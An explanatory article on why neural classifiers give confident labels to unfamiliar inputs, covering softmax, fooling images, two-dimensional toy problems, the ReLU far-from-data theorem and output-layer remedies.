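# Overgeneralization in neural classifiers: why networks confidently label unfamiliar inputs, and output layers designed to prevent it

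## What does it mean for a classifier to overgeneralize?

A neural classifier is a network of simple computing units trained on labelled examples to sort inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. A network trained only on cats and dogs will therefore label a picture of an airplane "cat" or "dog", often with a probability close to one. Researchers call this overgeneralization, and it does harm when people rely on the probability. For example, engineers might design a self-driving car to return control to its driver when the classifier's probabilities are low. If the classifier labels an unfamiliar object with high probability, the car will not return control.

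### From input to probability

The hidden layers of the network turn an input into a list of numbers, the feature vector, which records how strongly various learned patterns are present. The output layer then computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each class. That raw score is the class's logit. Finally the softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K of the K classes into positive numbers that sum to one:

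p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The network predicts the class with the largest p_k, and that p_k is its confidence. This is the usual convention, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) follows it.

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Subtracting 100 from all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. An input with weak evidence for every class can therefore get the same confidence as an input with strong evidence for every class. Multiplying the original logits by five, however, raises the confidence from 0.67 to 0.993. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) say that unfamiliar inputs rarely produce evenly spread probabilities because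 of softmax's fast-growing exponential.

A softmax classifier's K probabilities all belong to known classes and must add up to one, so no output means "none of these". Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, call this the closed nature of softmax. The closest output to a refusal is a probability of 1/K for every class, but this is ambiguous because an ordinary photograph containing both a cat and a dog can also produce it.

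### Apples, watermelons and a 50 kg fruit

A classifier overgeneralizes when it assigns a known class, with high confidence, to an input unlike its training data. Spigler (2017), in *Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks*, attributes this to the way a classifier divides the whole input space among the classes it was trained on. In his example, a classifier trained only on handwritten 0s and 6s has to assign a 9 to one of those two classes, and it labels the 9 as a 6.

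An even smaller example comes from Kardan and Stanley (2016), in *Fitted Learning*, who proposed an output layer meant to curb the problem. The task is to tell apples from watermelons by weight alone. The training set holds two apples, of 0.2 and 0.25 kg, and two watermelons, of 5.25 and 7.3 kg. A typical classifier puts its border halfway between the heaviest apple and the lightest watermelon, at 2.75 kg, and its confidence grows with distance from that border. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap between the two logits grows by 2 for every kilogram:

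| Weight | In the training set? | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 kg | yes | apple | 0.993 |
| 1.5 kg | no | apple | 0.92 |
| 2.5 kg | no | apple | 0.62 |
| 5.25 kg | yes | watermelon | 0.993 |
| 7.3 kg | yes | watermelon | 0.9999 |
| 50 kg | no | watermelon | 1, to 40 decimal places |

The classifier labels the 50 kg fruit a watermelon with more confidence than it labels either of the real watermelons. Training does not prevent this, because it measures the classifier's errors at only four fruit weights.

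"Watermelon" is the sensible guess for a 50 kg fruit, and competition growers have raised watermelons heavier than that. A classifier also has to extrapolate to be useful. For example, it should recognize a 6 kg watermelon even if the training set contained none of that weight. But four fruits, none above 7.3 kg, cannot justify near-certainty about a 50 kg fruit, which might equally be a pumpkin.

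### The fooling images of 2015

An image has thousands of dimensions where the fruit had one, which leaves far more room for unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) searched for such inputs using two trained networks. LeNet classifies the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset and mislabels 0.94% of test digits. AlexNet, then a well-known standard, was trained to recognize 1,000 classes using the 1.3 million photographs in the ImageNet dataset.

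Nguyen and colleagues mainly used an evolutionary algorithm that stores the best image found so far for each class. At every step, it picks a stored image, changes it at random and runs the result through the network. If the network gives the new image a higher probability for some class than it gave that class's stored image, the new image replaces the stored one. One version, the direct encoding, started from random noise and altered pixel values independently. The other used a small auxiliary network to compute each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. They also tried gradient ascent, which calculates how each pixel should change to raise the chosen class's probability.

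For digits, both encodings produced images within 200 generations that looked nothing like digits but had a median confidence of 99.99%. Pixel noise was less effective on ImageNet. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, though images for 45 classes reached 99% or more. Regular patterns reached a median of 88.11% after only 5,000 generations, and gradient ascent produced mostly unrecognizable images at 99.99%. Images that people cannot recognise as any class but that the network labels with high confidence are called fooling inputs.

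The images did share some features with their target classes. The "starfish" image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. People who were told the label could often see why the network had chosen it, and a few images resembled their target. The search only had to produce features that distinguish a class from the other 999, and repeating one such feature raised the confidence a little further.

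The effect persists in newer architectures. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the two evolutionary searches on AlexNet and two later networks, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. It also added a cruder search, which starts from a black image, changes one random pixel value at a time and keeps each change that raises the target class's probability. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 classes, and its first two rows use the 2015 search lengths.

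| Search | AlexNet, 2015 | AlexNet, 2025 | ResNet-50, 2025 | ViT-B/16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pixels | 21.59% | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Regular patterns | 88.11% | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| One pixel at a time | – | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool with the old methods, although a search 25 times as long raised the median for regular patterns to 81.82%. The one-pixel search altered just 1.25% of its pixels. The mean for that search on ResNet-50 was 79.53%, so the median somewhat overstates the attack's success, which was lower for a minority of classes. Networks that match images to free text have a similar weakness. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger and Kun (2023) made single images that score highly against many different captions but look unrelated to them.

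### Learning a border and learning where the data lie

Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis is that their synthetic images get high confidence because they lie far from the borders between classes. A standard classifier is a discriminative model, which means it learns P(class | input), the probability of each class given the input, and it needs these borders to do so. The region on one side of a border can be far larger than the area the training examples occupy, so an image can be deep inside the region and still be far from any training example. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, later proved that ReLU networks, a common family, give high confidence to inputs at great distances from the training data.

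The missing quantity is P(input), the probability of encountering such an input. In the fruit example, P(watermelon | 50 kg) is almost one, while P(50 kg), estimated from the training set, is tiny. A generative model learns the joint probability of inputs and classes, which gives both numbers, so a user could discount P(class | input) whenever P(input) is low.

P(input) alone does not settle whether an input is unfamiliar, because the answer also depends on how the unfamiliar data are distributed. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* with two bell curves of standard deviation 1, one for familiar data centred on 0 and one for unfamiliar data centred on 2. The values −2 and 2 are equally probable under the familiar curve, so a perfect model of the familiar data would treat them alike. Yet the unfamiliar curve is about seven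 times as high as the familiar one at 2, and about 1/400 as high at −2. Some trained density models also assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones, as Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

### Measuring it

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one not drawn from the distribution that produced the training data. Researchers call it near if it resembles the known classes and far if it does not. Papers often use three measures of how a classifier treats such inputs.

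- **Mean maximum confidence** is the average confidence over a set of inputs. On OOD inputs, lower is better.
- **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random familiar input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.
- **FPR95** (false positive rate at 95%) is the share of OOD inputs that get through when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Lower is better.

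Suppose a classifier assigns a maximum confidence of 0.99 to ten familiar inputs, 0.95 to nine and 0.60 to one, and assigns 0.97, 0.93, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50 to five OOD inputs. Its mean maximum confidence on the OOD inputs is 0.82. The familiar input has the higher confidence in 87 of the 100 familiar–OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 0.87. A threshold of 0.95 accepts 19 of the 20 familiar inputs and one of the five OOD inputs, so the FPR95 is 20%.

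A classifier's confidence can be high on unfamiliar inputs and still separate them fairly well from familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a digit classifier had a mean confidence of 91% on random Gaussian noise, yet its confidence separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90. Mean maximum confidence on unfamiliar inputs measures overgeneralization directly, while AUROC and FPR95 measure how well a confidence threshold could detect those inputs.

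A network can also avoid confident errors on unfamiliar inputs by having low confidence on every input. If its confidence never exceeds 0.89, a threshold of 0.90 excludes all unfamiliar inputs, but it also excludes all genuine digits. Spigler therefore reports thresholded accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with confidence above the threshold.

### Overfitting, miscalibration and adversarial examples

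An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same kind. Nguyen and colleagues first suspected that LeNet was overfitted, since MNIST has only 60,000 training images. They turned to ImageNet partly to test the idea, but regular patterns also fooled AlexNet. LeNet's error below 1% on unseen digits is clearer evidence that a classifier can overgeneralize badly even when it generalizes very well to new members of its classes. More data may still help a little. Images designed to be classified as one of ImageNet's many dog and cat classes got lower confidence. The researchers suggest this could be because the network had seen more dogs and cats, or because a softmax over many similar breeds makes it hard for any one breed to get most of the probability.

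Guo and colleagues call a network calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that of 100 predictions made at 0.8, about 80 are right. They showed that the deep networks of 2017 often had confidence well above their accuracy, and that temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted constant, removed most of the gap. Confidence on familiar images can still be extreme. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median above 0.99999 for a classifier of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. A perfectly calibrated network can also overgeneralize, because calibration is an average over inputs like the training data, which exclude cases like the 50 kg fruit. Milder changes to the inputs matter too. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that, after temperature scaling, calibration error rose under distribution shift in every model tested.

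An adversarial example is a real input altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the network mislabel it, as when it labels a photograph of a lion a library. The right answer is still "lion", whereas a fooling image belongs to no class. Fooling images also come from a deliberate search, but overgeneralization needs no attacker, as the 91% confidence on plain noise shows. Confidence is also much better at separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones than clean images from adversarial ones. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested this across 14 models. The AUROC was 0.89 against SVHN (photographed house numbers) and 0.85 against CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). Against adversarial images it fell to between 0.37 and 0.02 as the permitted change grew. At 0.02, an attacked image almost always has higher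 confidence than a clean one.

### Open-set recognition and OOD detection

Overgeneralization is a fault that makes open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection hard. In both tasks, a system must classify inputs from the known classes correctly and reject inputs from any other class. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that, for ordinary classification, the two fields work on the same problem but traditionally test it differently. Open-set researchers split one dataset, for example by training on six of the MNIST digits and holding back four as unknowns. OOD researchers train on one whole dataset and test on another, and they more readily use extra outlier images in training. Recent work, such as *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026), also calls the fault "OOD overconfidence".

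Kardan and Stanley wanted a classifier that rejects everything unfamiliar, including noise. This goal is broader than open-set recognition, which in their view concentrates on unknown classes related to the task. Taken literally, their goal is too strict for many uses, because a cat photographed with a different camera is also out of distribution, and most users would still want the label "cat".

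Rejecting inputs with low softmax confidence helps only a little, Bendale and Boult found, because few unknown inputs get low probabilities. Li and colleagues tested softmax confidence and other scores computed from the logits on 14 more recent models trained on ImageNet. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, these scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average (a measure called FPR95). They argue that such scores measure uncertainty about which known label fits, and an unfamiliar input may not raise that uncertainty. For example, training on trucks and cars rewards only features that separate trucks from cars, and a dog may share enough of those features with a truck to get a confident label.

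## What do the two-circle and spiral problems show?

Researchers use problems with two inputs to see a network's output everywhere, including where there are no training data. They train the network on points from a few curves in a plane, run it on a fine grid and colour each grid point by the output. Plotting a classifier's confidence at 100 values of each input takes 10,000 runs of the network. The same plot for MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels each, would take 100⁷⁸⁴ runs. CMU's *Two Spirals*, the description of a benchmark from the 1980s, recommends two-dimensional problems because researchers can display the response of any unit in the network.

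### Two concentric circles

Kardan and Stanley sampled 1,258 training points uniformly from two circles centred on (0, 0). The inner circle is one class and the outer circle is the other. Each class probably has 629 points, since going once round a circle in steps of 0.01 radians gives 629 points, which is half the total. Any two different radii will reproduce the problem, and the examples here use 0.5 and 1.

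The training points lie exactly on the two circles, so there are none inside the inner circle, between the circles or outside the outer one. The ideal output for each class is therefore a thin ring, high along that class's circle and low elsewhere. The ring's width is a matter of choice, because the training points provide no basis for estimating how far from the circle a member of the class might lie.

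Kardan and Stanley trained two conventional networks on these points, one with a single hidden layer of 200 units and one with layers of 400, 300 and 200. The deeper network came closer to the border that leaves the most room on both sides, which is a circle midway between the two classes. The shallow network gave the inner class a high output at many points outside the inner circle. Both networks also gave the inner class a high output in the hole inside the inner circle. The two softmax outputs add up to one, so the map for the outer class is the exact complement of the map for the inner class and covers the plane outside the border.

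They take the deeper network's map as a hint that deep models are easier to fool. One picture of each network is weak evidence for this, especially since the deeper one has about 182,000 weights and biases and the shallow one has about 1,000.

A good border between the classes does not prevent high confidence far from the data, as a simple rule shows. Suppose the inner class's logit exceeds the outer class's by 20 × (0.75 − r), where r is the distance from the centre. The border is then ideal, at r = 0.75, and the confidence is 0.993 on both circles. At the centre of the hole it is 0.9999997, and at r = 3 it differs from 1 only in the twentieth decimal place. Confidence drops below 0.9 only in a band about 0.22 wide around the border. That band lies in the empty gap between the circles, but confidence is low there because the two logits are nearly equal, not because data is missing. A rule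 with the same confidence on the circles and low confidence everywhere else would have the same training error.

### A spiral inside a circle

The points in the two-circle problem are evenly spread. For a harder test, Kardan and Stanley sampled 500 points from a circle of radius 1.1 and 500 from a logarithmic spiral inside it:

x = 0.3e^(0.1t) cos t,  y = 0.3e^(0.1t) sin t

Here t runs from 0 to 4π, which is two full turns, and the samples are spread evenly over t. That makes them uneven along the curve. The spiral's distance from the centre is r = 0.3e^(0.1t), and a small step dt moves a point along the curve by

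ds = √(1 + 0.1²) × r dt ≈ 1.005 r dt

Equal steps in t contain equal numbers of points, but each step covers a longer stretch of the curve than the last, so the number of points per unit length is proportional to 1/r. Over the whole spiral, r grows by a factor of e^(0.4π), or about 3.5, and the density falls by the same factor.

| Position on the spiral | Distance from centre | Training points per unit of length | Distance to the outer circle |
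|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 132 | 0.80 |
| After one turn | 0.56 | 70 | 0.54 |
| End | 1.05 | 38 | 0.05 |

The unevenness tests whether a model's output reflects how common an input is, as well as whether such inputs occur at all. A conventional network again learned only a border between the classes, while Kardan and Stanley's proposed output layer followed the thinning of the points. A generative adversarial network (a model trained to imitate data) reproduced the shape roughly but not the thinning.

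The sparse end of the spiral is also the end that almost touches the other class, as the last column of the table shows. If a network's confidence fades towards that end, it is therefore unclear whether the low density or the nearby border is the cause. Sampling the spiral the other way round, with the points crowded at the outer end, would separate the two explanations. It is also debatable whether confidence should fade with density, since an input can be rare in the training data and still be familiar.

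This problem is easy to confuse with the older benchmark that CMU describes, in which two spirals, one per class, coil three times around the origin and around each other. Each class has 97 points. Point i, counting from 0 to 96, lies at an angle of iπ/16 and a radius of 6.5 × (104 − i)/104, and changing the sign of both coordinates gives the matching point of the other class. The score is the time a network needs to learn all 194 training points. One standard method needed an average of 20,000 passes through them, although a lookup table would solve the task at once. The score therefore measures how hard a winding border is to learn and does not depend on how the network labels the rest of the plane.

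Some researchers who looked at the rest of the plane wanted the opposite of what Kardan and Stanley want. *Feedforward Neural Networks with Diffused Nonlinear Weight Functions* (Rataj, 2003) reviews earlier attempts at the benchmark. One network had learned every training point, but its border was rough and in places cut across the arms of the spirals. Rataj also faults radial basis function networks, whose units respond mainly to inputs near a chosen centre, because their output far from the samples bore little relation to the classes. Rataj saw this as a lack of "long range" generalization, but it would be a good start for a classifier that should recognise its limits.

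### Three rings side by side

In the two-circle problem, the inner class wrongly fills only the hole, and the outer class wrongly fills only the plane beyond the circles. Spigler used a layout of three rings in which every class can make both errors. Each ring has an inner radius of 0.6 and a thickness of 0.1. The rings are centred on (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), with 1,000 points sampled uniformly from each. Their thickness also makes the region each class should cover well defined.

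The classifier had two hidden layers of 200 units and was trained for 50,000 steps on batches of 64 points. Its softmax output divided the whole plane into three regions, so it labelled most points in it wrongly. The hidden layers were also part of an autoencoder, a network trained here to reconstruct its input from a noisy copy. Their features were good enough to reconstruct the training points, but the softmax layer still labelled everything else.

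### The hole and the far plane

Points in the hole of the two-circle problem are surrounded by training data and lie no farther from it than the inner circle's radius, whereas points outside the outer circle can be any distance away, with all the data on one side. Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks become confident far from the data, but their theorem concerns inputs multiplied by ever larger numbers. Multiplying (0, 0) by any number leaves it at (0, 0), so the theorem cannot explain why the network confidently labels points in the hole.

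A method can even cure one failure while being unable to cure the other. The clearest case comes from Bayesian neural networks, which keep a range of plausible values for each weight and use the spread of the resulting predictions as a measure of uncertainty. A common shortcut, called the mean-field approximation, treats the weights as varying independently. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, analysed this shortcut for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive one unchanged. If only the output weights wᵢ and the bias b vary, the variance of the output y at input x is

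Var[y(x)] = Σᵢ Var[wᵢ] hᵢ(x)² + Var[b]

where hᵢ(x) is the output of hidden unit i. Each hᵢ(x)² is a convex function of x, meaning that its value midway between two points is at most the average of its values at those points. The whole sum is convex too. Now apply this to the two circles. The centre of the hole is midway between opposite points of the inner circle, so if the variance is low all round the circle, it must be low at the centre, however high it climbs far away.

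The proof covers the variance of a raw output in a small network, so it does not apply directly to softmax confidence. But the problem also appeared in networks that the proof does not cover. Foong and colleagues sorted several real regression datasets by one input at a time, trained on the outer two thirds, and tested on the missing middle third. On two of the datasets, the mean-field method failed about as badly as ordinary training, while an older approximation that lets weights vary together avoided such failures. A later paper, *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), found that with five inputs, the mean-field method and another popular approximation were often more confident between two clusters of data than at the clusters.

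The hole in the middle of a ring also caused a problem for Spigler, who corrects the classifier by multiplying its output by a score based on how well an autoencoder reproduces the input. The reconstruction error is small wherever the density of the data is locally flat. This includes the peaks, where the training data are, but also low points such as the hole. He therefore had to add a second factor, based on the curvature of the density, to lower the score at these low points. This factor can also lower the score of valid inputs.

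### What a two-dimensional plot can prove

A single plot can prove that a network can find a good border and still be confident where it has no data. It can also refute a claim that a particular design always avoids this. It cannot establish that a design is safe, even in two dimensions, because it covers only the region inside its frame. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) plots the confidence of a network trained to be unsure on a supplied set of outliers. In the close-up plot, confidence fell with distance from the data as intended, but a wider plot showed high confidence farther out. For the same reason, Kardan and Stanley's claim that the conventional network "generalizes to infinity" on the two circles needs a theorem to support it.

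Adding inputs creates problems that do not appear in two dimensions. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) extended the two-circle problem to 500 dimensions, using spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. Their network trained on 50 million points and made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. A deliberate search still found mistakes on the spheres, on average only 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The same model, trained on just 100 points in two dimensions, made no mistakes on the circles.

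They also plotted flat slices through the 500-dimensional space. A slice in random directions showed an almost perfectly circular border. A slice along a direction found by the search showed a badly warped border, and the network confidently assigned some points to the inner class even though they were more than twice as far from the centre as the inner sphere. In another slice, the network mislabelled the entire outer circle. A slice of a large problem can therefore miss errors of a kind that would be visible in a full plot of a small one.

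Two-dimensional plots can also make real networks look worse than they are. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) studied image and text networks on eight datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions often drifted towards the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that guess is 10% for each. Unfamiliar inputs tended to produce weaker features in the later layers, which left the network's fixed bias terms to determine the output. Most of these inputs were sketches, corrupted photographs and other variants of known classes, so the result is weaker evidence about inputs unrelated to those classes. Adversarial digits, however, moved predictions away from the cautious guess. Speckled noise on photographs of faces did the same in a network that estimates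 age, possibly because the network treated rough texture as wrinkles.

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, argue that softmax confidence fails on two-dimensional problems because those problems are so simple. A network with two inputs has hardly any features to extract, whereas an image classifier learns to filter out whatever doesn't help distinguish its classes. Points in a plane can also lie arbitrarily far from the data, but pixel values have a fixed maximum. To test the filtering idea, they trained a network on digits shrunk to 9 × 9 black-or-white pixels, then ran it on about 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence looked like noisy digits. This test comes closer than most to searching the whole input space, but it still covered less than one in 10¹⁶ of the 2⁸¹ possible patterns.

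Pearce and colleagues also estimated how much the failure visible in the plots matters on images. Networks trained from scratch on each of five image datasets, and tested against the other four, separated familiar from unfamiliar images with a mean AUROC of 0.884. They attribute 0.042 of the shortfall from a perfect 1.0 to unfamiliar images landing in regions where softmax is too confident, though this figure also includes the effect of overlap between the known classes. They attribute the remaining 0.074 to familiar and unfamiliar images having the same feature vectors, which no output layer could tell apart. The two-circle problem barely tests for this second cause, because the label depends on both coordinates and the network can discard little of the input.

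The split between overlapping features and overconfident regions depends on how well the density model fits the feature vectors, and it varies widely between datasets. For CIFAR-100, overlapping features account for 0.175 and overconfident regions for 0.020. Overconfident regions account for more than overlapping features on MNIST (0.032 against 0.005) and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing (0.097 against 0.015). The two-circle and spiral plots are therefore a better guide to classifiers of simple greyscale images than to classifiers of varied colour photographs.

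## Why does confidence rise far from the training data?

Far from the training data, the logits of many networks are linear functions of the input, so logits with different slopes keep moving apart as the input gets farther away. Softmax turns this growing gap into near-certainty. Hein and colleagues proved this for ReLU networks. Their proof also covers leaky ReLU units (which shrink negative inputs instead of zeroing them), convolutional and residual layers, and average and max pooling.

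### A network made of straight pieces

A network with one input x, two hidden units and two classes, A and B, is enough to show the idea:

h₁ = max(0, x),  h₂ = max(0, 1 − x)

z_A = 1.2h₁ + 0.5,  z_B = 0.7h₁ + 2h₂ + 1

One hidden unit switches at x = 0 and the other at x = 1. These two points divide the x-axis into three regions, and both logits are linear in each.

| Region | Logit of A | Logit of B | A's lead over B |
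|---|---|---|---|
| x below 0 | 0.5 | 3 − 2x | 2x − 2.5 |
| x from 0 to 1 | 1.2x + 0.5 | 3 − 1.3x | 2.5x − 2.5 |
| x above 1 | 1.2x + 0.5 | 0.7x + 1 | 0.5x − 0.5 |

The border between the classes is at x = 1, where both logits are 1.7.

Larger networks work the same way. As long as no hidden unit switches on or off, each layer only multiplies by fixed weights and adds fixed constants, so the whole network reduces to

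f(x) = Vx + a

Here V has one row of slopes per class, and a holds one constant per class. With a single hidden layer, V = W₂SW₁ and a = W₂Sb₁ + b₂, where W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are the weights and biases of the two layers. S is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each hidden unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off.

N hidden units have at most 2ᴺ on–off patterns, so the number of regions is finite. Each region is also convex, so the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it.

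### Following a ray to its last region

For any input x, the points tx move along a ray from the origin as the number t grows. Each region is convex, meaning it contains every point between any two of its points, so the ray cannot leave a region and return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

In that last region, the logit of class k is t(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is the class's row of V. Let c be the class with the largest v_k · x. Its lead over any other class j is

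z_c − z_j = t (v_c − v_j) · x + (a_c − a_j)

The second term is constant and the first grows in proportion to t, so the lead grows without limit. The softmax probability of class c depends only on these leads:

p_c = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−(z_c − z_j))), summed over all other classes j

Every term of the sum shrinks towards zero, so p_c tends to 1. In the small network, the ray to the right eventually stays in the region above x = 1, where A leads by 0.5x − 0.5. The confidence in A is 0.5 at x = 1, 0.989 at x = 10 and 0.9999 at x = 20. To the left, B leads by 2.5 + 2|x|, and the confidence in B is 0.99997 at x = −4. The training data affect these numbers only through the weights.

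The theorem requires that no region's V contain two identical rows. If both logits had a slope of 0.7 above x = 1, the rows there would be identical, so A's lead would stop growing and the confidence would level off. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network breaking it except where its output is constant. Even then, the exception would cover only rays that end in the region where the rows are identical. How to train a network so that the rows of V are identical in every outer region is an open problem.

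The theorem holds for almost every direction. Two rows can differ and still give the same slope along a particular ray, such as one parallel to the border between two classes. A randomly chosen direction has zero probability of producing such a ray, but a ray nearly parallel to a border may have to go very far before the confidence gets high, and the theorem doesn't give that distance. It also doesn't prove that the winning class is wrong.

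### Rescaling and averaging the outputs

Temperature scaling slows the rise but does not stop it. With a temperature T of 5, A's lead in the small network falls from 0.5x − 0.5 to 0.1x − 0.1.

| x | Confidence, T = 1 | Confidence, T = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.989 | 0.711 |
| 20 | 0.9999 | 0.870 |
| 46 | above 0.999999999 | 0.989 |
| 96 | above 0.999999999 | 0.9999 |

Rejecting low-confidence inputs does not help, because the network gives its highest confidence to inputs far enough from the training data. Hein and colleagues conclude that only a change of architecture can remove the problem. They also proved that a network of radial basis functions avoids it. These functions respond only near chosen centres, so the network gives all classes almost equal probabilities far from its training data.

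Averaging several networks is a common way to estimate uncertainty. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) analysed such averages for ReLU networks, including ensembles (networks trained separately) and dropout (one network run repeatedly with random units switched off). They proved that four common uncertainty scores each settle at a fixed value as one input feature grows, and concluded from this that the scores cannot reliably identify unfamiliar inputs.

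The proof doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a fixed score can still be a useful warning. Suppose three of the five networks in an ensemble become certain of class A and the other two of class B. The average confidence settles at 0.6, which would stand out if familiar inputs got 0.99. The ensemble fails to give a warning when all its members extrapolate to the same class. In Ulmer and Cinà's plots of a problem with two interlocking crescents, ensembles and dropout both had large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty. An ensemble trained to keep its members diverse had less area like this.

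### How far an input has to go

Hein and colleagues measured the distance on normally trained networks. They generated images of uniform random noise, multiplied each by increasingly large factors, and recorded the smallest factor at which the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The table gives the median factor over 10,000 trials for each of four training sets.

Most of the enlarged images were invalid because they had pixel values above the maximum of 1. The researchers therefore also moved these values back into the permitted range and counted how many images the network still labeled with more than 95% confidence. The middle column shows how many uniform noise values are calculated to exceed the maximum at the median factor.

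| Training set | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Values above the maximum at that factor | Images above 95% confidence once back in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 33% | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 96% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 88% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 90% | 99.8% |

The factors are modest, given that the theorem concerns behavior at infinity. They also differ a lot between datasets, and confidence on ordinary noise predicts them poorly. On smoothed noise within the valid range, the MNIST network had the lowest mean confidence of the four, at 46%, yet needed the smallest factor. The two tests used slightly different noise, so the comparison is rough.

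Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, but the last column shows that this range offers little protection in practice. After the values are moved back into the range, a typical SVHN test image is almost entirely white with a few darker specks, yet the network still assigns nearly full confidence to one digit. However, the factor was chosen to produce high confidence, so these percentages are the result of a simple search, not the share of all noise images that would receive high confidence. Training on noise raised the median factor on three of the four datasets, but the networks still eventually reached 99.9% confidence.

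### Inputs with no upper limit

Some inputs, such as time, have no natural maximum. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) studies networks that predict the severity of a patient's disease from a brain scan and its date. It extends the theorem to cases where only some of the inputs grow. A scan that stays the same adds a fixed amount to each unit in the first layer, as a bias does. The network is then equivalent to a smaller ReLU network with time as its only input, so the original theorem applies.

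Ulmer and Cinà had already proved a version for a single growing input. Their proof requires every class's logit to have a non-zero slope for that input, and no two classes to have the same slope. In one of their plots, about 6.3% of the points had at least one zero slope, all in one corner region.

Hoffmann and Klein trained networks on scans from 2005–2008, sorted into three stages of disease. They measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For a network that used only the current scan and date, it was 0.10 on test scans from the training years, 0.52 on scans from 2016–2022 and 0.55 on scans from 2023–2025. The two later test sets have only 92 and 11 scans. The network was also much less accurate on them, which would raise the calibration error even if confidence stayed the same.

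Their simulation allows a check on this. For a network that also used each patient's history, accuracy fell from 78% to 14% outside the training period, and the calibration error there was 0.64. Calibration error is at least the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so the average confidence was at most about 0.78. That is far too high for a network that is right 14% of the time, but well below the near-certainty that the theorem predicts in the limit.

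On the real scans, the network that used patients' histories had errors of only 0.22 and 0.28 in the later periods. The theorem covers this network too, so two networks subject to the same limit can differ in how overconfident they are at a realistic distance from the training data.

### Hidden units that level off

Rashid and colleagues proved a partial converse of the theorem. Along a ray, confidence can tend to 1 only if the gap between the largest logit and every other logit grows without limit. Any component that keeps the logits bounded therefore prevents confidence from getting arbitrarily close to 1.

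Sigmoid hidden units limit how far one class's score can exceed another's, because each unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The lead cannot exceed the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' output weights, plus the difference between their biases. This limit can still be high. With 200 hidden units, weight differences of 0.1 and equal biases, it is 20, which corresponds to a two-class confidence of 0.999999998.

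GELU units, which are common in transformers, are a smooth version of ReLU. Their output is close to zero for large negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to GELU. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) have since measured how GELU networks extrapolate. They trained networks with one hidden layer to learn x² from inputs between −3 and 3.

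A network of 64 GELU units output about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, growing roughly in a straight line on both sides. A single GELU unit grows on only one side, but 34 of the units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones, so some units kept growing in each direction. Of 15 networks with between 4 and 128 units, 14 grew on both sides. A sigmoid network levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, still well above the training values, none of which exceeded 9.

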